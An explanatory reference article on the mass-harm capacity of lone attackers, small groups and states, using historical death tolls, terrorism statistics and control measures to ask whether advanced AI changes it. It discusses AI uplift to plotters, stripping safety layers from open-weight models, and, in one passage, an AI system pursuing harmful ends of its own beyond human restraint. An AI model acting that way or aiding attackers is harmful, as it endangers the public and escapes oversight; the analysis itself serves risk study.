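# How much harm malicious people and institutions can do, and whether advanced AI changes it

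## The question and the terms it needs

A small number of individuals, groups and governments would kill very many people if they could. Researchers on terrorism, state violence and arms control have long studied what stops them. In recent years people who work on AI safety, the field concerned with harm from artificial intelligence, have begun studying this too, because would-be mass killers are stopped partly by a lack of knowledge, skill and willing labour, and advanced AI might supply all three.

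What limits the harm a person can do varies from case to case. Grégoire Moutaux, a French far-right extremist, went to Ukraine in June 2015. He was planning 15 attacks on mosques, synagogues, bridges and other infrastructure during the Euro 2016 football championship. He had the motive and the targets but no weapons, so he offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles, grenade launchers, explosives and detonators. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border in May 2016. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026), a study of how smaller wars might add to the dangers of AI, recounts the case.

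Sheikh Hasina, the long-time leader of Bangladesh, had no such shortage. During mass protests in the summer of 2024, her government imposed curfews and authorised the security forces to shoot anyone who broke them, according to the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024) reports, citing two serving officers, that the army chief then met his generals and they decided troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. Hasina fled to India the next day.

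In both cases somebody else's refusal was decisive. The serviceman refused to supply the means, and if Moutaux had got his explosives some other way, he would have needed nobody's permission to use them. The generals already had the means but refused to obey, so more rifles would not have helped Hasina. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes both limits. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. An autocrat needs people to carry out his orders, and they often balk.

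People easily confuse the destructive power of a weapon with the harm one person can do alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, illustrates the growth of destructive power with a series of single attackers. A person with a rock might harm 5 people, a person with a bomb 100, and in 1945 "one person" with a nuclear weapon could harm 250,000. No one person could do that in 1945. A government ordered the bombing, an aircrew carried it out, and an enormous wartime programme had made the bomb. The series shows how much harm weapons can do but little about how much a lone individual can do, and most of the subject concerns the gap between them.

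### The terms

Mass-harm capacity is the number of people an actor could kill or gravely injure with the means and helpers within its reach. A leader's capacity depends on who will obey, and it can collapse overnight, as Hasina's did. Two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, give a sense of where "mass" begins. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as treating a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage.

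A small group is a handful to a few dozen people acting without a state's resources. A lone attacker is the limiting case.

"People required" is the number of willing participants a given harm needs, from the planners to those who carry it out. Moutaux's plot required at least two, himself and a seller, but the seller turned out not to be willing. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a 2024 survey of arguments that AI could endanger humanity ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), uses this number in one of its arguments. Large projects have always needed the labour of many people, which handicaps projects that most people would refuse to join, and especially those that others would work to stop. Genocide is an example of both. If AI does the labour, the handicap shrinks. The same page lists the obvious objection that the argument identifies an effect without indicating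 its size.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with the same person using other available tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) uses search engines, open documents and ordinary software as the baseline, so a chatbot that recites a textbook provides little uplift to somebody who already has the textbook. It also criticizes existing studies of harmful uplift, several of them by AI companies, for having too few participants, lacking proper control groups and using methods too different to compare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that a trial may not find. Uplift can be zero, and it could be negative if an AI system confidently gives bad advice.

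The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, defines a related term, marginal risk, as the risk a new model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The two can differ, because a new model might add almost no risk beyond last year's models when those models had already added a good deal beyond the internet. A developer could then truthfully report a small marginal risk at every release while the total risk kept rising.

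An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent makes plans, copes with uncertain outcomes and may delegate to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A chatbot can advise someone plotting harm, but an agent can also do part of the work, so it affects how many people the plot requires as well as what each of them knows.

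Safeguards are the measures an AI developer takes against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs, monitoring accounts and banning some of them. These work best when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run or alter it without the developer's supervision. Anterola and colleagues include the type of access as a multiplier in their risk model. The multiplier is 1 for access through a developer's public interface and less than 1 for vetted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights, since users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools. How much more is a guess, and they acknowledge that the numbers in their model are their own assumptions.

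### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a three-factor formula for the harm to expect from catastrophic terrorism:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often someone tries, the success rate is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm a successful attempt does. This decomposition has been called standard, and it has a long history. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) urged the US Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues) quotes the department's then secretary on "the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence", which are roughly the same three factors.

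Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups each attempt two bombings a year, for a total of ten attempts. Each attempt has to get through three stages: obtaining materials (a probability of 0.5), building a working device (0.2) and delivering it without being caught (0.5). Anterola and colleagues treat cyberattacks this way, as a series of stages that must all succeed, with each probability conditional on success in the earlier stages. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a success rate of 0.05. If a successful bombing kills 20 people, the expected toll is 10 × 0.05 × 20, or 10 deaths a year.

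If an AI system helped so much that every group that got the materials built a working bomb, the success rate would rise to 0.5 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the expected toll would rise fivefold to 50. Help with building could not raise the toll any further in this example, because it doesn't affect the other two stages. The police could cancel this increase by catching nine deliveries in ten instead of one in two.

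Technology in general has most visibly affected severity, by making weapons more destructive. It also affects the other factors (more people attempt attacks when weapons are cheaper), and it can reduce severity, as vaccines do in an outbreak. Policing mainly affects the number of attempts and their success rate. The prospect of prison deters some attempts, control of materials blocks others, and interdiction, which means stopping a plot before it causes harm, lowers the success rate. Once an attack has succeeded, the police can do little to limit its severity, and that work falls to doctors and rescue crews.

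AI could in principle change all three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the change in attempts by "volume uplift", which is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes with AI, divided by the same product without AI. Suppose five groups carry out the imaginary country's ten yearly bombings, and AI draws in five more. If all ten groups kept to the old pace, volume uplift would be two, and expected deaths would double even if nobody became more competent.

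Kempkey and colleagues expect AI help with planning to affect attempts and successes before it affects severity. A plotter can't ask a manual follow-up questions, and any conversation with a human mentor could be overheard or lead to betrayal. They argue that an AI system can answer questions without exposing the plot to anyone else (though this may not hold if the developer monitors its users). So they judge a rise in both attempts and successes "a realistic possibility" in the near term and likely as AI improves. They consider a rise in severity unlikely for now, because a plotter still has to get materials, build the weapon and place it undetected. Moutaux's case is consistent with this, since an AI adviser might have improved his plan, but he would still have had to find someone to sell him explosives.

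In those judgements, "likely" means only that the factor probably rises, by an unspecified amount. The judgements also assume that violent groups get access to sufficiently capable systems. AI Impacts lists the counterargument that if AI supplies general brainpower, it should speed up protective work along with destructive work.

The formula also applies to rulers, with some adjustment. Hasina's weakness was that she depended on others to obey. Each person a plan requires adds another way for it to fail, because that person may refuse, prove incompetent or inform the authorities. Reducing the number of people required could therefore make plans more likely to succeed, even if nobody's weapons improved.

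The formula can give the same result for very different dangers. Ten attempted bombings a year, at the original odds, give 10 expected deaths a year. So does one attempt per century with a one in ten chance of killing 10,000 people. A society can recover from the bombings, learn from them and adjust its policing. The rarer attack would succeed on average once in a thousand years, and the first evidence that the precautions were inadequate might be the catastrophe itself.

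### What would count as a change in kind

The atomic bomb raised the same problem of classification. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, conceded that conventional explosives and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively, but he thought the bomb let a few aircraft do at once what had taken an air force a long campaign. He concluded that the military's chief purpose had to shift from winning wars to averting them. His reasoning is useful here because he looked for an arrangement that had worked before and would no longer work, and did not treat a bigger explosion as enough by itself.

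The four tests below take a similar approach. A change that meets any one of them would count as a change in kind. The tests are this reference's own, and other people could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

First, does a harm that needed hundreds of willing people become possible for a few? This covers both the terrorist cell that no longer needs a staff of specialists and the ruler who no longer needs soldiers. The test is about consent, because until now anyone planning a very large crime has had to find many people willing to help, any of whom might refuse or report them.

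Second, can a small group do far more harm than any such group has done so far? "Far more" means a multiple of the historical record, since somebody will eventually beat any record by a little. Either test can be met without the other. For example, five people might become able to run a weapons programme that once took hundreds, yet kill fewer people than the deadliest attacks by small groups so far.

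Third, do controls that tolerate some failures stop being enough? Nearly all existing controls tolerate some. On 28 August 1944 about a hundred V-1 flying bombs approached England and only four reached London. This was a great success for the defence, but it would have been a disaster if those four had been atomic bombs. Brodie wanted any international system for suppressing bomb production to promise "practically 100 per cent effectiveness", a standard that nobody applies to a police force. In the imaginary country, suppose each successful attempt killed a million people instead of 20. Controls that defeated 99 of every 100 attempts would still let one through every ten years. Even a tiny number of determined people would then matter a great deal, including those whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilisation even at great personal sacrifice.

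Fourth, is there a new kind of actor that neither punishment nor dependence on others restrains? It would have to escape both restraints. A suicide attacker is already beyond punishment, but he still needs materials and often the silence of people who know him. A dictator may be beyond the reach of the courts but still needs an army that obeys. An AI system pursuing harmful ends of its own is the obvious candidate, though it might depend on people for electricity, computers and much else.

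Anything less is a change in degree, which can still be very bad. When AI solved the bomb-builders' problem in the example, expected deaths rose from 10 to 50 a year. But each bombing killed as many people as before and took as many to carry out, and the police still knew how to deal with it.

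## How many people individuals, small groups and states have killed

Judging whether small groups are about to do far more harm than before requires knowing how much they have already done. The table lists some of the deadliest deliberate acts by individuals, small groups and states. Its death counts exclude the perpetrators. It gives deaths per perpetrator, the inverse of the killers-to-killed ratio, because "157 deaths each" is easier to read than "0.006 killers per death".

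The death tolls for Uiryeong, Shijiazhuang, Norway, Nice and Mumbai come from *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that draws partly on Wikipedia's list of mass murderers. The essay gives 84 or more deaths for Nice, but the toll rose to 86 as victims died of their injuries. The other tolls are the commonly published totals.

| Actor | Act | Year | Means | Perpetrators | Deaths | Deaths per perpetrator |
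|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Bath School, Michigan | 1927 | Explosives | 1 | 44 | 44 |
| One person | Uiryeong, South Korea | 1982 | Firearms, grenades | 1 | 56–62 | 56–62 |
| One person | Shijiazhuang, China | 2001 | Explosives | 1 | 108 | 108 |
| One person | Daegu subway, South Korea | 2003 | Fire | 1 | 192 | 192 |
| One person | Oslo and Utøya, Norway | 2011 | Bomb, firearms | 1 | 77 | 77 |
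| One person | Germanwings 9525 | 2015 | Airliner | 1 | 149 | 149 |
| One person | Nice, France | 2016 | Lorry | 1 | 86 | 86 |
| One person | Las Vegas | 2017 | Firearms | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Small group | Air India 182 | 1985 | Bomb in luggage | Unknown | 329 | Unknown |
| Small group | Oklahoma City | 1995 | Truck bomb | 2 | 168 | 84 |
| Small group | 11 September attacks | 2001 | Four airliners | 19 | 2,977 | 157 |
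| Small group | Mumbai | 2008 | Firearms, bombs | 10 | About 170 | 17 |
| State | Hiroshima, aircrew only | 1945 | Atomic bomb | 12 | 70,000–140,000 | 5,800–11,700 |
| State | Hiroshima, whole bomb programme | 1945 | Atomic bomb | 130,000 | 70,000–140,000 | 0.5–1.1 |
| State | Rwandan genocide | 1994 | Machetes, clubs, firearms | About 200,000 | 500,000–800,000 | 2.5–4 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The Chinese authorities blamed one man for the Shijiazhuang bombings, and outsiders have had little chance to verify this. Canadian courts convicted only one man over the bombing of Air India 182, so the size of that plot remains unknown. The number of killers in Rwanda is the least certain figure in the table, because estimates differ severalfold.

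### What the deadliest attackers used

None of the deadliest acts by one person involved a novel weapon. The worst was an arson attack on a train in Daegu that killed 192 people. Many of them were on a second train that had pulled in alongside the burning one, so the death toll reflects the railway's fire safety at least as much as the arsonist's abilities. The Germanwings co-pilot crashed a plane that his employer had trusted him to fly. In Norway, Anders Breivik spent months on a bomb that killed 8 people, then killed 69 with guns.

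Attackers who tried more exotic weapons have mostly killed fewer people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had nerve gas and a military helicopter, and its best-known attack killed about a dozen (Snyder-Beattie 2015, *Small groups, dangerous technology*). The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

The highest death toll caused by one person has also grown slowly. A farmer killed 44 people at Bath School in 1927, and the highest undisputed toll since then is the 192 at Daegu, a little over four times as many. World population roughly quadrupled over the same period. The true growth in the toll may be smaller, because nobody would have established the cause of many deadly fires and sinkings a century ago. Including EgyptAir 990, which crashed in 1999 with 217 people aboard, would raise the figure a little, but the cause is disputed. American investigators attributed the crash to the relief first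 officer's handling of the controls, and Egypt's government rejected that conclusion.

*Myth of the Lone Villain*, a post on The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, goes further and proposes that an individual's power to kill has not increased at all. Kelly asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill with fire, poison, a sunken boat, a machine gun or other means, and no answer went beyond the hundreds. He presents his claim as a hunch and admits that he did not go through the historical record. The table supports him on the order of magnitude, but it does show a fourfold rise. It can't show how many people a lone attacker could have killed with better luck or more skill.

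Working together raised the total number of people killed much more than the number killed per attacker. The 19 hijackers of 11 September killed 2,977 people, or about 157 each. That is close to the number the Germanwings co-pilot killed alone, and fewer than the Daegu arsonist killed. The ten Mumbai gunmen killed about 17 people each, even with training, arms and live advice from Pakistan.

### Who counts as a killer

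For Hiroshima, the number of deaths per person responsible depends on who is counted. Twelve men flew in the aircraft that dropped the bomb, and estimates of the dead by the end of 1945 run from about 70,000 to 140,000. Counting only the crew gives between 5,800 and 11,700 deaths per man, at least 37 times the hijackers' average. But the crew needed the bomb, and the Manhattan Project, which built it, employed 130,000 people by Kelly's figure. Counting those people instead gives between about half a death and one death per person. Kelly does the calculation for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together, with 100,000 to 400,000 dead, and also gets roughly one.

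He uses this to argue that technology has not made killers more productive, but he does not apply the same rule throughout. He includes the people who made the bomb in his count. For the 11 September attacks, he counts the hijackers and mentions al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters, but leaves out the people who built the airliners.

"People required" counts only willing participants. It excludes aircraft workers, who had no idea that anyone would fly their product into a building. It also excludes most of the Manhattan Project's staff, because the army hid from them that they were building an atomic bomb. This secrecy let the government use their labour without needing the agreement of people who might have objected to a bombing. For Hiroshima, the count includes the political leaders, scientists, officers and airmen who knew what the weapon was for and went along with it. There were many more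 than 12 of them, but far fewer than 130,000.

The average of 157 deaths per hijacker also falls when the count includes everyone else who knowingly planned, paid for or prepared the attacks. If there were 80 such people (an invented number), the average would be about 30 deaths per person.

By any count, states have killed far more people than individuals or small groups have. Snyder-Beattie judged that in 1995 states were still largely the only actors that could realistically kill millions, and he left open how long that would last. Their lead owes little to advanced weapons. In Rwanda, for example, the government recruited killers on a vast scale, and many of them used machetes.

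### The statistics of attack size

A list of extreme cases doesn't show how often to expect them. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) studies attacks of all sizes, using a database of 28,445 terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and June 2006. Only 10,878 of them injured or killed anyone. The 9,101 that killed people caused an average of 4.35 deaths each. The largest, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7 per cent of all the deaths in the database. (The database treats each place hit that day as a separate event.)

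A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that events far above the average are rare but much less rare than they would be for a quantity like human height. Clauset and colleagues point out that if Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution, around 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The curve they fitted is a power law. The probability of an attack with x deaths is proportional to x raised to the power −α, where α, the scaling exponent, measures how fast large attacks become rarer. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, put α at about 2.4 for attacks killing at least 10 people, in a later version of the data with 13,274 deadly attacks up to 2007. Summing the probabilities of all attacks of size x or more gives

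Share of these attacks killing at least x people = (x / 10)^−1.4

Multiplying the minimum death toll by ten therefore divides the frequency of attacks by 10^1.4, or about 25. Of the attacks that kill at least 10 people, about one in 25 kills at least 100, and about one in 630 kills at least 1,000. The same ratio applies at every size, so the formula has no threshold separating "major" attacks from ordinary ones.

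Clauset and Woodard then asked whether 11 September was an outlier. They removed it from the data, which left a coordinated truck bombing at Sinjar in Iraq in 2007, with about 500 dead, as the largest event. From the remaining attacks they drew thousands of random samples, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and fitted a power law to each. This showed how much the estimate depended on which large attacks happened to occur. On average, the fitted power laws gave a probability of 0.000027 that any one deadly attack would kill at least 2,749 people. The probability that none of 13,274 deadly attacks would be that large is (1 − 0.000027)^13,274, or about 70 per cent, so the chance of at least one was about 30 per cent.

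Letting the starting point of the tail vary raised the estimate to 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 18 to 67. Two other heavy-tailed curves, the stretched exponential and the log-normal, gave 19 and 11 per cent. The conclusion that 11 September was not a statistical fluke holds for all of these curves. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026) calls the attack an "extremely large outlier", but this describes how it looks on a chart of daily deaths and doesn't contradict the calculation.

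A typical attack is therefore a poor guide to severity in the expected-harm formula. A few enormous attacks account for a large part of the total harm, and a country may go decades without one.

The power law also implies that a future attack could be deadlier than any so far. Compared with an attack as deadly as 11 September, one with ten times the deaths is 25 times less likely, which makes it rare but conceivable. Extending the curve to a million deaths gives roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack over a series as long as the one from 1968 to 2007. I would put no weight on that last figure, because Clauset and Woodard fitted the curve to attacks made mostly with bombs, guns and fire, and even a more successful bombing would not spread from person to person as an epidemic does.

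The curves diverge as the death toll rises. The log-normal and the stretched exponential eventually fall faster than any power law, so estimates that differ threefold at 2,749 deaths would differ far more at a million. The data are not enough to show which curve is right. Clauset and colleagues thought in 2007 that they could reject the log-normal, but with a larger dataset Clauset and Woodard could not. A power law also has to stop holding at some death toll. For international attacks, where attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 1.93. With an exponent below 2, a power law has an infinite average, which is impossible with a finite population.

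Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on the number of deadly attacks. With about 2,000 a year, as in 2007, the three curves gave a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September. With 400 a year the range was 4 to 12 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 64 to 94 per cent. No such attack occurred, which is compatible with all but the highest of these estimates and so does little to show which curve is right.

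The method also assumes that the process producing attacks stays the same. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published response, objects to forecasting rare human events from their history alone. In 1864, someone forecasting only from past cases would have expected no American president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but three were. The response also favours models in which one attack makes others more likely. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (Guo, 2019) instead found that the timing of more than 30,000 attacks in some 7,000 cities looked random and memoryless, though the death tolls again followed a power law. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) found heavy tails in the worst-hit countries but also clusters of high-casualty attacks, and warned that many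 countries may have under-reported severity, especially before 2000.

Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that technology and politics change, and that their data include only attacks that got past the prevention measures of the time. The curve therefore reflects both what terrorists attempted and how well police stopped them, and it might have looked quite different if the police had been worse or the plotters better advised.

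Nobody has established why the pattern exists. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) offers one explanation, in which terrorist cells keep merging and breaking up. The model gives an exponent of 2.5, close to the observed 2.4. If the severity of attacks depends on how large cells can grow before they fall apart, a technology that let small cells carry out attacks as severe as those of large cells would change the curve, and past frequencies would be a poor guide to future ones.

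### Is the killers-to-killed ratio falling?

*Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, a 2019 Nautilus article by Phil Torres, reports the political scientist Daniel Deudney's claim that the ratio of killers to killed is falling, so that a few people are becoming able to kill very many. Deudney calls the result "omniviolence". The article's main illustration comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines three people sending millions of tiny armed drones into New York. If one drone in ten found a victim, the three would have killed a million people. Russell argues that a million guns need a million people to fire them, whereas software could direct the drones.

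That example is hypothetical, however, and the historical evidence for a falling ratio is thin. Among the single attackers in the table, the strongest evidence for a decline is that the highest death toll has risen fourfold since 1927, but nobody has exceeded the Daegu figure in the two decades since that attack. Only the Hiroshima aircrew show a dramatic fall, and they had the support of a state.

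A commenter in the online forum thread *Consequences of increased ability to kill* objects that people killed on a modern scale long before they had modern weapons. He attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, more than to Hitler, and claims that the Mongols killed more people when they sacked Baghdad than Allied bombers did in five German and Japanese cities, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki. These medieval death tolls are very uncertain, but even a fraction of them would show that a ruler with a willing army could kill millions without industry.

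The objection counts against the idea that mass killing requires destructive technology. It is a weaker objection to Deudney's claim, which is about how few people mass killing takes. Genghis Khan needed tens of thousands of horsemen willing to follow him, and any successor who lost the army also lost the capacity to kill on that scale. Russell's three attackers would need no one else except a supplier who sold to them without asking questions.

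Kelly responds to such scenarios by arguing that powerful technologies take many people to build and run, and that the more people a killing project needs, the more resistance it meets. This explains the historical record well, but it will hold in the future only if such projects continue to need many people, which Deudney doubts.

### The Rees–Pinker bet

In 2017 Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a $400 bet on this disagreement through the website Long Bets, with the winnings going to charity. Rees predicted that a single episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting before the end of 2020. Pinker bet against it.

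In their joint article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), the two men disagree about the risk of extreme events. Rees argued that rare, extreme events dominate the overall risk, so long stretches of steady improvement can mislead people. He worried most about a deranged loner with biological expertise who did not care who became infected. Pinker accepted that pandemics and wars have thick tails, but he thought any specific, extreme kind of event that had never happened before was unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, that fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a pathogen, and that complex plots tend to collapse through mishaps, incompetence, defection and surveillance. Rees answered that one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

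Covid-19 killed well over a million people in 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured a natural origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but both men thought a leak was possible and agreed to wait.

Rees and Pinker later agreed on a rule for settling the bet. Ridley, a science writer and friend of both, reported in the *Spectator* in December 2024 that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said by the end of that year that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. None had done so, and Ridley, who himself believed there had been a leak, expected Pinker to win because of bureaucratic inertia. In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, Pinker (2024) explained that the rule came from the forecasting site Metaculus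 and wrote of "my winning the bet", but granted that this did not resolve the scientific question. He had told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at 0.6, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin.

Pinker, who was on course to win the bet, thought it more likely than not that the event he had bet against had happened. The outcome is much clearer for deliberate attacks, because neither man claimed that anyone had released the virus on purpose, and no bioterrorist came anywhere near causing a million casualties. Rees's wording covered both accidents and attacks. An accident requires only people who handle dangerous pathogens, and many hundreds of laboratories employ them, whereas an attack also requires that one of them wants to kill. If the leak theory is correct, a handful of researchers who had no wish to kill anyone started a pandemic that caused more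 deaths than the Hiroshima bomb.

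## How societies contain dangerous individuals

A person planning a mass killing usually needs a weapon, so the earliest control is on what people can buy. People whose jobs give them access to something dangerous are vetted instead. After that, the authorities have to notice a plotter, judge how serious the danger is and, if necessary, lock the person up.

### Weapons and the materials for making them

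Governments license guns, ban some types, and restrict the chemicals used to make explosives. European Union law keeps the public from buying the most dangerous of these chemicals above set concentrations, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Such rules stop some people and force others to approach a seller who may refuse or call the police, as Moutaux's seller did.

Australia provides the best-known evidence on guns. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the country banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought back about 650,000 weapons. The public health researcher Simon Chapman and colleagues counted 13 shootings that each killed at least five victims in the 18 years up to the ban, and none in almost 20 years after it. The ban may not fully explain the change, because New Zealand, which kept many of the same guns legal, also had no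 comparable massacre between early 1997 and the Christchurch attack of 2019.

Licensing does not stop people who appear legitimate. In December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney, using guns that the father held legally. Before his 2011 attacks in Norway, Anders Breivik posed as a farmer to buy fertiliser. Norwegian customs had given the security service his name because of another chemical purchase, but the service did not examine the tip for months.

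These controls also do not stop anyone who uses an everyday object. According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025, nine of them with a blade. Knives limit how many people an attacker can kill, so weapons controls may still save lives when they fail to prevent an attack. However, lorries and the means to start a fire are just as easy to get, and they were used in two of the deadliest acts by one person.

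### Vetting people with access

Pilots, nuclear weapons crews and researchers who study dangerous pathogens need access to things that could kill many people, so employers check these workers before granting it, and some keep checking afterwards. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program does both for people who work with nuclear weapons. It covers their medical history, finances, drug and alcohol use and behaviour, and supervisors must report any worrying change.

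A second safeguard is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon and each of the two people present must know enough to recognise a wrong move by the other. This raises the number of people needed to misuse a weapon from one to two. If one worker in 10,000 were willing to do so (an invented figure), the chance of both workers in a random pair being willing would be one in 100 million. The chance would be higher if such people sought each other out. One worker can also sometimes deceive or overpower the other.

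The Germanwings crash of 2015 shows how both methods can fail. The co-pilot had hidden from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work, and he locked the captain out when the captain left the cockpit. Europe's aviation regulator then recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. German airlines adopted the rule but dropped it in 2017, arguing that it did not make flying safer.

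There is little direct evidence that vetting works. During the Cold War, the American programme for vetting nuclear weapons workers removed thousands of people a year, often for drug or alcohol abuse, but nobody knows how many would have done anything terrible. No one has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authority, but that might have been true even with weaker vetting, if very few workers wanted to. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel advising the US government, recommended against a similar national programme for pathogen researchers, partly because it found little evidence that screening could predict who would become dangerous.

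### The anthrax letters

The panel was responding to the anthrax attacks of 2001, in which the main suspect was a vetted scientist. In September and October of that year somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army researcher, but by 2007 it was concentrating on Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2008 the government paid Hatfill a settlement worth $5.8 million and cleared him. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, and in 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

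No court tested that conclusion. The government's case rested on a genetic link between the spores and a flask in Ivins's keeping, on unexplained late nights in his laboratory, and on his behaviour and mental state. Many other people had access to material from the flask, but the FBI said it had ruled them out. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the genetic findings were consistent with the spores coming from the flask, but that the science alone could not establish their origin. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the statistical basis of the genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he could have prepared the spores unnoticed.

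A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists found the circumstantial case against him persuasive. It also found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. He had told a counsellor of a plan to poison somebody. He had also signed forms allowing the army to see his psychiatric records, but the army never obtained the records.

If the FBI was right about who sent the 2001 anthrax letters, the vetting missed a man whose own therapists were alarmed by him. If it was wrong, the sender very probably still got the material from a laboratory and was never caught. The United States has since required FBI checks on everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens. It also spent heavily on defence against bioterrorism, which increased the number of people who need checking.

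### Tips, leaked intentions and intelligence

Most would-be attackers have no privileged job, so the authorities have to find them some other way. Many reveal their intention to do harm, often to friends or online, which threat specialists call "leakage". In a 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists, Paul Gill and colleagues found that 64 per cent had told family or friends what they intended. All 119 had carried out or planned attacks, so the study can't show how many people say similar things and do nothing.

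Preparing an attack also leaves traces. Europol describes two young men in Belgium who wanted to attack a public figure in September 2025 and were detected through their online searches about explosives. One investigation can also lead to another. LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* reports a speech in which the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that investigating a 13-year-old right-wing extremist had helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack.

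Detection works best against ambitious plots, because each extra helper, purchase or message gives the authorities another chance to notice. A man who picks up a kitchen knife and tells nobody gives them almost none. Europol finds low-level attacks particularly hard to disrupt because they take so little planning. Societies have therefore been best at stopping the plots that would have killed the most people. Any technology that replaces helpers would weaken this advantage.

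### How many plots the authorities stop

Ten EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks for 2025, a total that includes plots the police foiled and attempts that failed.

| Type of terrorism | Completed | Failed | Foiled | Total | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jihadist | 9 | 0 | 15 | 24 | 5 |
| Right-wing | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Left-wing and anarchist | 11 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Other or not specified | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
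| All | 22 | 3 | 20 | 45 | 6 |

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025) recorded 34 completed, 5 failed and 19 foiled attacks in 2024. In Britain, the head of MI5 said in October 2024 that the service and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage plots since March 2017.

According to the 2025 figures, the authorities foiled 44 per cent of all attacks and 63 per cent of jihadist attacks. The overall rate is lower mainly because left-wing and anarchist attackers, who mostly targeted buildings and vehicles, completed 11 of their 12 attacks. Neither percentage reliably measures how well the police perform.

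Each EU country decides for itself which terrorist attacks to report. France reported 11 foiled attacks in 2025 and Germany none, although German police arrested a man that April on suspicion of preparing a serious act of violence after weapons training in Lebanon. Police across the EU made 53 arrests for preparing a jihadist attack, but countries reported only 15 foiled jihadist attacks. Several arrests can belong to one plot, but the gap also suggests that some suspected plots are never counted. The total of 120 attacks for 2023 includes 26 separatist attacks from 2021 and 2022 that France reported late. The figures cover only what national law treats as terrorism, so they omit most school shootings.

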